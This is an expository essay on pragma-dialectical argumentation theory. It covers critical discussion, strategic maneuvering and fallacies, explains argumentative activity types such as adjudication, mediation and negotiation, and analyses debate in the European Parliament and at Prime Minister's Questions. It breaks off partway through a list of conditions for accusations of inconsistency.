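# Argumentative activity types: how institutions change what counts as reasonable argument

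## Reasonableness and persuasion in argument: the basic model

Argumentation means giving reasons to win acceptance for a claim that someone doubts or rejects. Argumentation theory, which draws on philosophy, linguistics and rhetoric, studies how people argue and when they do so reasonably. People argue at home, in trials, in parliamentary debates, in medical consultations and in advertisements, and a move that is ordinary in one setting can be objectionable in another.

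A threat to walk away is one such move. A buyer in a piano shop hears a price of 6,000 euros, offers 5,000, and says she will leave if the seller refuses. Van Laar and Krabbe (2019), in *Pressure and Argumentation in Public Controversies*, regard this as a legitimate tactic in competitive bargaining, even when the buyer is bluffing. The seller may prefer no deal to a bad one, and a bluffer risks losing a deal she wanted. A scientist might similarly tell a colleague that she will leave their joint project if he keeps questioning her statistics. Her threat gives him a motive to keep quiet but no reason to think the statistics are right. Van Laar and Krabbe find no role for such pressure in a discussion meant to settle a question on its merits.

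Explaining the difference requires an account of what a discussion on the merits would look like. Pragma-dialectics provides one. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing this theory in Amsterdam in the 1970s.

### Standpoints and the burden of proof

A standpoint is a claim that someone puts forward and can be asked to defend. When another person doubts or rejects it, the two have a difference of opinion. Whoever defends the standpoint is its protagonist, and whoever questions it is the antagonist. One person can play both parts. For example, if two partners disagree about selling their house, each may defend a view and question the other's.

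The protagonist has the burden of proof, which is the obligation to give reasons for a standpoint when asked or when their role requires it. *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2001) treats this obligation as procedural. It divides the work of testing a standpoint and implies nothing about how plausible the standpoint is. A person who only doubts the standpoint has nothing to prove, but takes on a burden of their own if they assert the opposite. Claims that both sides accept as starting points need no defense.

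Some theorists, including Nicholas Rescher and Douglas Walton, hold that a good first argument shifts the burden of proof to the doubter. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that it only passes the initiative to the doubter, who must then ask pertinent questions, and that the protagonist has to answer them until none remains open.

When both sides in a dispute have a standpoint, one of them has to defend theirs first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, compare two short quarrels. In one, the owner of a broken vase accuses someone of dropping it and, when that person denies it, demands proof of the denial. In the other, a speaker mentions that a friend's train leaves at ten, and the listener thinks it leaves at another time. The demand for proof is out of order in the first quarrel because the accuser should begin, but in the second it is fair to let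 the objector begin. The person who disturbs the shared assumptions has to go first, and an accusation upsets what the two people had taken for granted about their relationship, while a piece of travel information normally does not. This reasoning applies only where there is no more definite rule. In criminal courts and parliaments, fixed procedures determine who begins.

### Critical discussion

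Pragma-dialecticians judge argument by comparing it with a critical discussion, the ideal model of an exchange aimed only at resolving a difference of opinion on the merits. The difference is resolved when the arguments lead the protagonist to give up the standpoint or the antagonist to give up the doubt. A vote or a coin toss can end a dispute without resolving it, because everyone may keep the same opinion. Van Eemeren (2017), in *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices*, stresses that the model, which serves as a benchmark, does not describe any existing practice.

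The model has four stages. A quarrel between neighbors from *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2015) can show what each stage is for. Sally tells John that he should teach his dog not to bark at night, because the noise wakes her every night. John answers that the dog hardly barks. In the original, the next turn goes badly, but we will first suppose that it goes well.

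In the *confrontation stage*, the two find out what they disagree about. John might be denying that the dog barks much, or that he ought to do anything about it. He makes clear that he means both.

In the *opening stage*, the parties settle who will defend which position and which shared starting points they will argue from. Sally agrees to go first. Both parties also agree that waking a neighbor every night would be a good enough reason to train a dog, and that a written record of the noise would count as evidence.

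Reasons and criticism follow in the *argumentation stage*. Sally produces a list of dates and times. John asks how she knows she heard his dog and not the one across the road, and she replies that she saw his dog at the fence.

In the *concluding stage*, they establish the result. If John has no doubts left, he accepts that he should train the dog. If Sally could not answer his question, she withdraws her standpoint. Her failure would not prove that the dog is quiet, since John would still have to defend that claim.

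Real arguments are rarely this orderly. People leave shared assumptions unspoken, wander off the subject and return to the starting point halfway through. An analyst who uses the model therefore has to reconstruct the exchange by adding what the speakers left implicit, dropping what is irrelevant to the dispute and putting the moves in order.

The model defines a fallacy as a breach of one of its rules of conduct. The first rule protects the freedom to advance standpoints and to cast doubt on them. Sally breaks it in the original version of the quarrel when she tells John that she will harm the dog if he keeps saying it hardly barks. Logicians traditionally call this fallacy *ad baculum*, an appeal to the stick. Van Laar and Krabbe define it narrowly as one party making clear that it will punish the other for making or maintaining some contribution to the discussion. On their account, a reward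 can do the same damage. They cite a Dutch conservationist who said that ministry officials had promised him support in Brussels if he dropped his legal action and retracted a critical letter. The minister denied that his officials had applied pressure.

This definition also explains why bargaining allows what the piano buyer does. She pressures the seller to lower the price, and the seller can still maintain that the piano is worth 6,000 euros. But if she threatened to damage the shop's reputation on social media, van Laar and Krabbe would call it blackmail and out of order even in bargaining, because a compromise should be one that both parties accept voluntarily.

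A second rule obliges anyone who advances a standpoint to defend it on request. A speaker can break this rule by openly refusing, or less obviously by introducing a disputed claim with "it is clear that", giving a personal guarantee in place of a reason, or wording the claim so that no evidence could count against it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser give the example "The Frenchman is essentially intolerant". Pointing to tolerant Frenchmen can't refute this claim, because the speaker can always reply that they aren't essential Frenchmen.

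The third rule is that criticism must address the standpoint the other party actually advanced. If John replied that he would not get rid of his dog just to please Sally, he would be committing the straw man fallacy, because she never demanded that. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Labrie (2021) pair each rule with its typical violations: pressure and inappropriate personal criticism for the first, evading or shifting the burden of proof for the second, and misrepresenting the other side's standpoint for the third.

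### Strategic maneuvering

Sally wants a fair test of her standpoint, but she also wants John to agree with her so that she can sleep. In the first two decades of pragma-dialectics, its theorists said little about this wish, which was a subject for rhetoric, the study of what persuades an audience. In the late 1990s van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser added it to the theory as strategic maneuvering, which means trying to win the argument while keeping to, or appearing to keep to, the standards of reasonableness. They thought a person could consistently want a dispute resolved and want it resolved in their own favor.

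In *Strategic Maneuvering*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2006) distinguish three aspects of such maneuvering. An arguer chooses what to talk about from the material available at that point, adapts what she says to the audience, and chooses how to present it. Sally could talk about her sleep or about tenants' rights, and she may expect her sleep to make more impression on a neighbor. Knowing that John is fond of the dog, she could point out that a dog that barks all night is probably unhappy. She could call the noise "terrible" or merely "regular". A single remark usually involves all three choices, though one often stands out. In an appeal to an authority, it is the choice of material, and in the emphatic repetition of a standpoint, it is the presentation.

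Arguers try to win in different ways at each stage of a discussion, and the ways they can become unreasonable also differ. The table follows van Eemeren and Houtlosser's 2001 account.

| Stage | Aim on the merits | Aim of winning | Example of going too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | Make clear what the difference of opinion is | Steer it toward the issues and positions that suit one's own side | Pretending that there is no real disagreement |
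| Opening | Agree on roles and starting points | Obtain the most convenient roles and starting points | Acting as if only the doubter has something to prove |
| Argumentation | Test the standpoint | Make the strongest case or the strongest attack | Repeating questions that the other side has already answered |
| Concluding | Establish whether the defense succeeded | Claim victory | Treating a failed defense as proof of the opposite |

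Moves like those in the last column are derailments. A derailment is strategic maneuvering that breaks a rule of critical discussion and is therefore a fallacy. The arguer has let the wish to persuade override the commitment to a reasonable exchange. Derailments are hard to spot because every kind of maneuver has sound and fallacious versions, with no sharp line between them. Arguers also have an interest in hiding derailments, since looking unreasonable makes them less persuasive. They therefore tend to stretch an acceptable kind of move rather than use an openly unacceptable one.

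Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested how well one such disguise works. In a second version of the neighbors' quarrel, Sally strongly advises John to stop the barking and adds that he surely would not like it if somebody harmed his beloved dog. She is still threatening him, but she phrases the threat as friendly advice, and the harm now seems to come from someone else. The researchers asked 93 Dutch secondary school pupils to read 42 short dialogues and rate how reasonable the last remark in each was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Undisguised threats averaged 2.81, threats phrased as advice 4.39, and two kinds of sound argument 5.17 and 5.74. In a second experiment, with 128 older students and new dialogues, the averages were 2.74 for undisguised threats, 3.76 for disguised ones and about 5.6 for both kinds of sound argument.

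Disguising the threats clearly made them seem more reasonable, though not fully reasonable. It is less certain how much of this effect came from deception. In one disguised item, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, since it would be a nuisance to look for another leading lady. Some readers may have taken this as real advice rather than a threat.

### From the model to real settings

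People also judge the same kind of move differently depending on the setting. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports an experiment in which 92 pupils rated replies in 48 short dialogues on the same seven-point scale. In 36 of the dialogues, the reply was a personal attack that called the other speaker ignorant, pointed to a hidden interest, or alleged inconsistency. The attacks averaged 3.75 and sound replies 5.29. Pupils rated attacks lowest in scientific discussions, higher in political ones and highest in domestic ones. They rated allegations of hidden interests or inconsistency as unreasonable only in the scientific setting. Their ratings of sound replies hardly varied with the setting.

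According to the pupils' instructions, a scientific discussion is meant to resolve a difference of opinion and come closer to the truth, while politicians are trying to persuade. So the ratings may well reflect what the pupils thought each exchange was for. But the dialogues also differed between settings, and an accusation of tobacco funding is more serious than a suspicion that a child wants his mother's camera. The ratings also can't show whether people *should* be more lenient in politics.

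Some settings seem to require moves that the model excludes. In a critical discussion, one side's failure to prove its standpoint never establishes the opposite. Yet van Eemeren and Houtlosser concede that when someone must reach a final decision or act at once, proceeding as if the opposite had been established may be the only justified course. Whether an appeal to authority is appropriate also depends on the setting. Their 2006 article notes that citing a law code can properly complete an argument in court but may not be an appropriate way to finish one in a public debate. They conclude that the rules stay the same across established practices, or activity types, but the tests for a breach can differ. Other theorists dispute this conclusion.

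When van Eemeren and Grootendorst presented their model to lawyers, policy-makers and academics in the late 1970s, the listeners asked what they could learn from it about arguing in their own fields. Van Eemeren recalls that the two had no adequate answer. A court has to reach a verdict, a patient and a doctor have to settle on a treatment, and an advertiser has to sell something. Such institutional exchanges have purposes other than resolving a difference of opinion on the merits, which raises the question of what happens in them to the freedom to doubt, the duty to defend and the ban on straw men.

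## What an argumentative activity type is

To answer that question, pragma-dialecticians first needed a way to describe the exchanges. In *Theoretical Construction and Argumentative Reality*, Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2005) introduced the argumentative activity type, a conventional practice that researchers can recognize by observing how people communicate in different areas of life. Negotiation is one of their examples. Because such practices are cultural artifacts, researchers learn what a negotiation involves by looking at how people negotiate.

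The 2005 account does not explain why a practice has the conventions it has. Van Eemeren (2010), in *Strategic maneuvering in conventionalized communicative practices*, added that the conventions serve an institutional point, the purpose for which the activity type exists. According to van Eemeren, the institutional point of a parliamentary debate is to reach a well-considered decision on a policy proposal. A member may care more about getting a clip on the evening news, but she has to pursue that personal aim in a way that still passes as a contribution to the decision.

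The institutional point of an activity type is not always obvious. *In Varietate Concordia* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2009) gives the political interview a general point, preserving democracy, and a more specific one, making the politician clarify and justify a position. Van Eemeren later described the point as enlightening the audience. An interviewer who lets a minister explain a complicated plan unchallenged might enlighten the audience without making her justify it. Anyone who judges a move by its contribution to the institutional point therefore has to argue for one description of that point over the others.

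The definition also rests on the assumption that conventions arose because they served the point of the practice. Van Eemeren and Garssen connect their approach with rational choice institutionalism, a school of political science that explains institutions largely by their effects and treats their creation as deliberate. But a convention can also survive out of habit, or because it suits the people in charge. It is safer to use the definition to ask whether a convention serves the point of the practice today.

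### From domain to speech event

Van Eemeren's later scheme has four levels. A *domain* is an area of social life, such as legal communication. Within it, people use one or more *genres*, which are broad ways of communicating for a purpose. The main legal genre is adjudication, in which a third party decides a dispute. *Activity types* put a genre into practice, and those for adjudication include court proceedings and arbitration. A *speech event* is a single occasion. Van Eemeren and Garssen's example is the defense pleading at O.J. Simpson's murder trial.

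The levels help to separate what the practice requires from what a speaker chose. For example, the conventions of the activity type allow the defense to address the jury before it decides, and in one speech event of that type, Simpson's lawyer chose to tell the jurors to acquit if a glove didn't fit.

Some terms have changed meaning since the older literature. In 2005 van Eemeren and Houtlosser called adjudication and negotiation "activity types", but the later scheme calls them "genres". "Speech event" referred in 2005 to a kind of event, such as the criminal trial, and later came to mean one particular trial or speech.

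The linguist Stephen Levinson introduced the term "activity type" into the study of language use in 1979. Mazeland (2019), in *Activities as Discrete Organizational Domains*, quotes his definition, which describes a fuzzy category of bounded events that have a goal and limits on participants, setting and, above all, "the kinds of allowable contributions". Levinson's examples include teaching, a job interview, a dinner party and a football game, so his category covers activities where talk hardly matters.

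Levinson's main interest was in how people understand each other. In *Activity Types and Genres*, Archer, Jagodziński and Jagodziński (2021) illustrate the idea with the question "How are you?" Usually it is a greeting, but a patient who hears it from a doctor during a consultation will probably start describing symptoms. Levinson also compared the questions that teachers and lawyers ask. A teacher tells the pupil whether the answer was right, while a cross-examining lawyer uses the answers to build a case without commenting on whether they are right. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser focus more narrowly on how the setting affects an arguer's chances of winning by reasonable means.

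They took "speech event" from the ethnographer Dell Hymes, who distinguished speech events from genres because one genre can occur in different events. A sermon, for instance, can be given outside a church service. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser compare their activity types to Hymes's genres. In the four-level scheme, however, a genre is a broader category, one level above the activity type.

### Why the ideal model stands apart

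Observation can refute a claim about an activity type, which describes actual practice, but not the model of a critical discussion, which theorists worked out by analysis and do not offer as a description. If courts stopped hearing both sides, researchers would have to revise their account of court proceedings but not the model, because a standpoint that nobody may question would still be untested.

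Van Eemeren and Houtlosser insist that theorists should never equate an activity type with the ideal model of a critical discussion. Here they disagree with Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who give each type of dialogue its own goals and norms.

Their position has the practical advantage of letting analysts compare practices. An analyst who took each practice's conventions as the standard could say whether a speaker had followed them, but would have no common standard for comparing one practice's conventions with another's. Van Eemeren uses the critical discussion as the point of reference for every practice, and he expects the comparison to show how the practices differ.

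The drawback is that the descriptions are not neutral, because an observer who looks for the four stages of a critical discussion will tend to find them. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser write, for example, that parties in mediation usually conceal their arguments in emotional exchanges that seem spontaneous but are calculated. A family therapist listening to a divorcing couple in mediation might hear only two angry people. The model cannot be used to tell which interpretation is right, and the 2005 paper offers no evidence about what such parties intend.

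### A grid for comparing practices

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser compare practices by looking for the real-life counterpart of each stage of a critical discussion. The confrontation stage corresponds to the situation that starts the exchange, and the opening stage to the rules and concessions from which the parties argue. A concession here is anything that one party accepts and the other can build on. The argumentation stage corresponds to the form the arguments take, and the concluding stage to the ways the exchange can end. The table puts their results into plainer words, with ordinary argument for comparison.

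| | Ordinary argument | Adjudication | Mediation | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial situation | Difference of opinion; the parties decide | Dispute; a third party has the authority to decide | Disagreement; a third party helps but cannot decide | Conflict of interests; the parties decide |
| Starting points | Mostly unstated rules; stated and unstated concessions | Mostly written rules; formally established concessions | Rules that the mediator enforces without spelling them out; no openly recognized concessions | Partly explicit rules; explicit concessions that can change |
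| Argumentative means | Arguments for standpoints, in reply to criticism | Arguments that interpret facts and evidence | Arguments within seemingly spontaneous conversation | Arguments built into offers, counteroffers, promises and threats |
| Outcome | Joint resolution, or back to the start | Reasoned decision by the third party; no way back | Arrangement between the parties, or back to the start for now | Compromise or other agreement, or back to the start |

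Being able to go back to the start matters a good deal to the people involved. Sally and John, the neighbors with the barking dog, can stop arguing and each keep their opinion. A buyer and a seller who can't agree on a price can also walk away. A defendant can't, because the court will reach a decision whether or not he has persuaded anyone.

Adjudication, negotiation and mediation also differ in how institutionalized they are. Adjudication is the most institutionalized, with a precise format and codified rules on matters such as the burden of proof and acceptable evidence. In negotiation, which comes next, the parties may choose their own format but must then keep to it. Mediation has only a loose, informal format. The parties accept the mediator's rules, often reluctantly, and nobody can impose a result, although everyone expects the parties to reach an arrangement.

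The degree of institutionalization does not reliably predict how much freedom a participant has. Mediation has the fewest written rules of the three, yet a mediator who openly took the husband's side would be failing at the job. A defense lawyer works under far more rules but may openly side with her client.

### Room for maneuvering: a defendant, a mediator and a handyman

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser illustrate adjudication with a scene from *Max Havelaar*, a nineteenth-century Dutch novel by Multatuli. Lothario is accused of murdering a woman named Barbertje. A doctrine that goes back to the Greek rhetorician Hermagoras of Temnos gives a defendant four options. He can deny the act, point to a flaw in the procedure, argue that the killing was less than murder, or appeal to circumstances such as self-defense. Lothario denies the act. He adds that he fed, clothed and looked after Barbertje,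 and that witnesses will confirm he is a good man. Barbertje then walks in alive. The judge still sentences him to hang, on the ground that an accused man should not think well of himself.

The defendant therefore has a real choice at the confrontation stage, even in the most regulated of the three practices. The prosecution decides what to charge him with, but he decides what the dispute will be about, and each option commits him to a different case. Lothario's denial was his strongest option. It failed because he had to persuade the judge, who seized on a remark that had no bearing on the charge. The scene is satire, so it is little evidence of how real courts reason, but it shows the risk of saying more than the defense needs to whoever decides the case.

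The mediation example comes from a dispute over how much time a father, Bill, will have with his children. The mediator asks Bill's wife about his concern that the decision should be mutual. She says she wants the children to have time with him, but a stable arrangement comes first. The mediator asks how she would modify the proposal, and she suggests every other weekend and perhaps two evenings a week.

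The mediator has not put forward a standpoint. But the second question presupposes that the wife will modify the proposal rather than reject it, and her answer gives the parties something to work from. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser observe that such questions let a mediator do part of an advocate's work while the parties make all the assertions. The mediator can still influence the outcome, and the ban on taking sides mainly affects the form that influence can take.

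Mediators have similar opportunities at every stage. They can bring down unrealistic demands at the start, reinterpret what the parties have implicitly conceded, remind them of fairness, and help both save face at the end. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that the questioning mediator stays within the limits "at least in a formal sense". The qualification is fair, because a mediator whose questions all pressed the wife and never Bill would be neutral only in form. They mention a broader conception of mediation as the alternative, which would presumably let mediators do openly what they now do by asking questions.

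For negotiation, they invent a conversation between a man who is redoing a bathroom and the owner of the house. The man promises to finish the next day. He says the owner may pay him a week later, offers to paint the garden shed and do other odd jobs, and volunteers to look after the children on Saturday night so the parents can go out. Then he asks to borrow the car for a few days. The owner agrees, citing all the extra work, but keeps the car for Saturday night because the couple need it to go out.

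Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call this a package deal, in which the parties combine unrelated interests so that a gain on one point makes up for a loss on another. An offer to babysit would give a court no reason to decide for the person making it. In negotiation, such an offer is a legitimate way of adapting to the other party, because both sides can introduce new concessions and neither has to accept the result.

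The example fits their own grid imperfectly. In the grid, negotiation begins with a conflict of interests. Here the only possible conflict, over the car, comes up last, and the owner hardly needs the car. The handyman also never says that his offers depend on getting it. The owner accepts one favor after another before learning that there is something to give in return. The example would be more like the bargaining in the piano shop if the handyman had offered at the start to paint the shed in exchange for the car.

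### Using the grid: a job interview

The grid can also describe practices that the 2005 paper leaves out. A job interview is a useful test because it resembles adjudication in some ways and negotiation in others. Its institutional point is to find a suitable person for a post. The middle column of the table rephrases the grid as questions that readers can ask about any practice.

| Part of the grid | What to ask | Job interview |
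|---|---|---|
| Initial situation | What is in doubt, and who decides? | Whether the applicant suits the post; the employer decides |
| Starting points | Which rules and facts do the parties take as given? | Interviewers lead the questioning; the job description and the application form count as common ground |
| Argumentative means | What form do reasons and criticism take? | Reasons come as answers about past work, criticism as questions |
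| Outcome | How can it end, and can the parties go back to the start? | An offer or a rejection, usually some time later; the applicant may decline an offer |

The first row shows how the interview differs from a trial. In court, the prosecutor challenges the defendant's case and someone else decides, whereas interviewers both challenge the applicant's case and decide on it. The last row means that an applicant may answer every doubt about her standpoint that she suits the post and still be rejected because another applicant was better. The rejection doesn't show that her standpoint was wrong, and the interviewers need not claim that it was.

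Other conventions limit what the applicant can do. Archer and colleagues report that interviewers typically treat an applicant's first answer as complete and leave no room for corrections or for answers spread over several turns. Unlike someone in a critical discussion, she may never get the chance to repair a first argument that fails, so she has a strong motive to choose the safest material first.

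Archer and colleagues also recount Jonathan Culpeper and Dan McIntyre's analysis of two interviews in Danny Boyle's film *Trainspotting*. Renton, who has so far made a good impression, has to explain the gaps in his employment record. He describes his heroin addiction in detail and mentions shoplifting and benefit fraud. His friend Spud admits that he lied on his application form, but says he did it only to get his foot in the door and suggests that this showed initiative.

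Both replies have some merit as contributions to a critical discussion. Renton answers the question he was asked, and Spud withdraws a false claim. Spud also uses a version of one of Lothario's options by admitting the act and giving it a better name. But the application form is one of the interview's starting points, so admitting the lie casts doubt on everything else he has claimed. In the film, both men want to be turned down, but they would lose their unemployment benefit if they seemed not to be trying. They maneuver rather well toward their own aims, but an analyst who mistook those aims for the institutional point would badly misread the interview.

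### Hard cases

Van Eemeren uses "institutional" broadly, for any setting with established formal or informal conventions, even in personal relationships. The term therefore covers a chat between friends as well as a trial or a job interview, though a chat is less obviously an established practice. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) still give chatting as an example of a type of communicative activity in *Functional diversity of argumentative styles*.

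Even if the term covers chats, van Eemeren limits it by following the philosopher John Searle, who thinks of institutions as systems of rights and duties with socially constructed rules and sanctions. This suggests that a practice is fixed enough to count as an activity type if participants have grounds for complaint when someone departs from what people expect of it. Friends can reasonably object when one of them turns a chat into an hour-long lecture, though the sanction may be no worse than a change of subject. Two strangers who meet by chance in the street have almost no grounds for complaint beyond ordinary politeness.

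A discussion group that researchers set up only to record it is harder to classify. The linguist Per Linell, whom Archer and colleagues cite, counts it as an activity type but doubts that it is culturally fixed enough to be a full communicative genre. Van Eemeren's definition is more demanding. It requires conventions that developed to meet the needs of a domain, and the group has a purpose and perhaps some instructions, but no tradition. Its members will probably borrow conventions from something they know, such as a seminar, so an analyst would do better to start from those.

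Roles and expectations can also form within a single conversation. Mazeland analyzes a phone call in which a board member of a Dutch soccer club asks the coach how an evaluation session with his players went. Within three turns, the coach is reporting a list of the players' criticisms, and the board member has become his audience. When the board member begins to talk about his own experience as a coach, the coach resumes his report. The report ends after some minutes, and the two move on to the return of club clothing.

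Mazeland treats the report as a distinct activity with its own beginning, roles and end. Calling it a separate activity type would stretch van Eemeren's definition, because people give reports in business calls, in court hearings and at family dinners, and the institutional point that would explain the conventions belongs to those larger practices. But the call shows that participants can change what they are doing without leaving the setting, so an analyst who knows only the setting may not know which expectations apply at a given moment.

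Van Eemeren and Garssen call parliamentary debate inherently argumentative and the political interview essentially so, but some well-established practices contain little argument. A love letter normally contains none, and a prayer contains argument only by coincidence, as when the person praying asks for a favor and gives reasons for granting it. Van Eemeren and Garssen still allow researchers to call any of these practices an argumentative activity type when studying the arguments in it, so the label depends partly on what the researcher is looking for. Van Eemeren adds that filling in the grid is worthwhile only if argument is central to the practice or plays an important part on the particular occasion.

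The prayer shows why the restriction makes sense. Its argumentative means are easy to describe, since the person praying may mention past devotion or present need. The other three parts of the grid are harder to fill in, because nobody has voiced any doubt, the addressee makes no explicit concessions, and there is no agreed way to tell whether the argument succeeded. The grid would be useless for most love letters, but it fits one that pleads for a second chance after a quarrel, because the recipient has doubts, both people know what went wrong, and an answer may come.

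## How institutions limit an arguer's choices: parliamentary debate

The grid outlines how a practice normally runs. To explain why an arguer made one move rather than another, an analyst also needs to know the institutional constraints, also called "preconditions". These are the written rules and unwritten expectations that rule out some moves and make others possible.

In September 2008, the Dutch prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, told parliament that he would start on the next part of his speech. Mark Rutte, then in opposition, objected that Balkenende had not answered his question about asylum policy, and the chair agreed with Rutte. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2012), in *Strategic maneuvering in political argumentation*, trace this to the right of Dutch members to have the government answer any question they consider necessary for judging its performance. This right kept Balkenende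 from dropping an awkward topic and let Rutte bring it back.

Pragma-dialecticians would call this right a *primary* constraint. Primary constraints are official, usually written down, and mostly about procedure, while *secondary* constraints are unofficial expectations, mostly about content. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023) stress in *A functional diversity of argumentative styles* that secondary constraints, despite their name, can be vital to how people argue.

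### A speech in the European Parliament

The European Parliament decides on European Union laws together with ministers from the member states. In the plenary debates that van Eemeren and Garssen studied, a committee first prepared a report on a proposal, and a member called the rapporteur presented it. Other members then spoke in a preset order and for a set time. The political groups, which are alliances of like-minded national parties, shared out the speaking time. Only the president could interrupt. Speakers could give way to a colleague's question but rarely did. If the president had to call a member to order three times for straying from the subject, that member could lose the right to speak for the rest of the debate. Members voted within a few days.

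Most members spoke only once. They could criticize earlier speakers but could not reply to later criticism, so arguments were not fully tested. By 2013 the Parliament had a "Blue Card" procedure, which allowed direct reactions to a speech, according to *Argumentative patterns in discourse* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2013).

Van Eemeren and Garssen call the main secondary constraint the European predicament. Members are supposed to speak for Europe as a whole, but they also want to protect their own countries' interests and satisfy their voters. The table shows how time, order and this unwritten constraint affect the three aspects of strategic maneuvering.

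| Constraint | Choice of topic | Adaptation to the audience | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited speaking time | A few strong points, all on the subject | Answers to the objections colleagues are most likely to have | A compact, prepared speech |
| Preset order, usually one turn each | Early speakers choose freely; later ones can pick a weak point in an earlier speech | Later speakers know more about what colleagues accept | No interruptions, so a speaker can build up a series of examples |
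| European and national interests | Effects on several countries | Appeals to goals that all members share | General wording, even for a national complaint |

The entries on time and order follow fairly directly from the rules. The evidence for the unwritten constraint is what members said. In May 2008 they debated whether to keep using 5% of the aid for tobacco growers to pay for information about tobacco's harms. Diamanto Manolakou, a Greek member, complained of the cruel persecution of tobacco growers in general, but all her evidence came from Greece, where production had fallen by 73%. Janusz Wojciechowski, from Poland, took more care to sound European. He spoke of 120,000 farmers in old and new member states, cited the Greek case, and mentioned small tobacco farms in Poland and on the outskirts of Strasbourg, near where the Parliament was meeting.

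Members who opposed the tobacco subsidies appealed to the shared goal of a coherent European policy. Lily Jacobs asked whether it was not strange to fight smoking and fund tobacco production at the same time. Such an argument is useful in this setting because it favors no particular country. But incoherence alone does not show which policy should be dropped, so a tobacco grower could use the same argument to demand an end to the campaign against smoking.

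A December 2010 debate about hens shows how careful the wording could be. The European Union had decided in 1999 to ban battery cages from January 2012, and some farmers were going to miss the deadline. Jarosław Kalinowski, another Polish member, warned that enforcing it would cause a shortage of eggs and lead to imports from countries that still used such cages. He asked the European Commission to maintain the ban while also finding solutions for producers who were not ready. This would have softened the deadline considerably without his asking the Commission to give it up.

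Esther Herranz García was less cautious. She began with 400 Spanish producers who might disappear before turning to European production as a whole. The expectation therefore allows openly national examples, at least when the speaker connects them to a wider problem. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether a member is disguising a national interest as a European one or sincerely thinks the two coincide.

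Van Eemeren and Garssen assume that members mainly address one another, because the press pays little attention to these debates. This assumption doesn't fit easily with the predicament, since a member who wants to satisfy voters at home must also have them in mind, even if few are listening.

### Prime Minister's Question Time

Question Time in the British House of Commons allows direct exchange, which the European debates lack. Members question the prime minister for half an hour every Wednesday. Its official purpose is to hold the government to account, and members must phrase their arguments as questions about matters for which the prime minister is responsible.

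Members of Parliament have found a way to meet the formal requirements for questions without revealing their real topic until they stand up to speak. UK Parliament's *Prime Minister's Question Time* (2026) lists the questions for 7 January 2026. The first five, submitted on 18 December by members of three parties, all asked the prime minister to list his official engagements for the day. UK Parliament's *Prime Minister's Questions* (2010) explains that this "open question" entitles a member to ask a follow-up on any subject.

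The prime minister has more freedom in answering in the Commons than Balkenende had. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 18th March 2026* (2026), a copy of the official record, includes a complaint by Julian Lewis, a Conservative member, that the prime minister was berating members for not asking about a completely different subject. Lewis acknowledged that the Speaker, who chairs the session, had disclaimed responsibility for the quality of answers, so a member who gets a poor answer can't count on the Speaker to demand a better one.

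Accountability is at stake, but each party also wants to look fitter to govern than the other. An embarrassing fact about someone who asks a question about hospitals may serve that purpose better than a good answer. Answering criticism by accusing the critic of inconsistency, a move Dima Mohammed has studied, can serve both purposes.

Mohammed (2009), in *‘The honourable gentleman should make up his mind’*, discusses a 2002 exchange in which Iain Duncan Smith, the Conservative leader, asked Tony Blair whether the number of cancelled operations had risen or fallen since Blair came to power. Duncan Smith surely knew the answer, and Mohammed reads the question as a claim that the rise was a problem. Blair admitted a rise of about 20,000 but said that the total number of operations had grown by more than 500,000. Duncan Smith replied that hospitals had cancelled 80,000 people's operations on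 the day, and asked why. Blair said that the remedy was more investment, which the Conservatives would cut.

Duncan Smith then blamed the government for damaging the health service, citing the loss of 40,000 care home beds. Blair asked whether the Conservatives were arguing that the government was spending too little. He said that they had called its spending plans reckless and irresponsible, and that only the day before, Duncan Smith had claimed that the health service "doesn't serve anybody".

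On Mohammed's analysis, Blair was trying to exclude the criticism from discussion. If it was inconsistent with Duncan Smith's other positions, Duncan Smith would have to withdraw it, and Blair would not need to refute it. This would help Blair in the contest between the parties. It could also help the House of Commons hold the government to account, because members have reason to question a complaint about hospitals from people who oppose paying for improvements.

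Duncan Smith may not have been inconsistent. A person can think both that the government is damaging the health service and that more money is the wrong solution. Even the remark that the service does not serve anybody could be a complaint about its condition rather than a sign that he did not care about it.

Prime ministers can also use a written rule to keep criticism out of the debate. In 2008 David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, asked Gordon Brown about allegations that an official working for the mayor of London had channeled public money to organizations run by friends. Brown replied that this was a matter for the police. Mohammed connects this answer with the *sub judice* rule, which keeps Parliament from discussing current or impending court cases, and considers the answer institutionally acceptable. But Brown mentioned only a police investigation, which may never lead to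 a court case, so he seems to have stretched the rule.

### Holding a member to her party's plans

In June 2010, soon after Labour had lost power, its acting leader, Harriet Harman, asked Cameron about his government's first budget. She said everyone agreed that the deficit had to come down, but asked whether he would promise not to hit the poorest or throw people out of work. Cameron replied that "her Government" had set out £50 billion of cuts before the election. He said Labour should apologize for the mess it had left, say where its own cuts would have fallen, and recognize that his coalition was dealing with the problem.

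Cameron held Harman to those cuts because they were her party's plans, though he quoted nothing she herself had said in favor of them. In an ordinary argument this would be a straw man. If Sally's landlord had once said that dogs have to bark, John could not answer Sally as though she had said it.

Yet in *The Reasonableness Of Responding To Criticism With Accusations Of Inconsistency* (2010), Mohammed accepts that the plans of Harman's government commit her to the view that a government may plan cuts, presumably because parties in Parliament take positions collectively and an acting leader speaks for her party. Pragma-dialecticians can allow this without changing the rule against straw men, as long as they use a different criterion in Parliament for what counts as someone's position.

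It does not follow that Cameron's reply was reasonable. Mohammed sets five conditions for a sound accusation of inconsistency:

1. The criticism really commits the critic to the position that the accuser derives from it.
2. Something else really commits the critic to the opposite position.
3. The critic holds both positions at the same time.
4. The accusation is clear enough for the critic to see what she has to reconcile.
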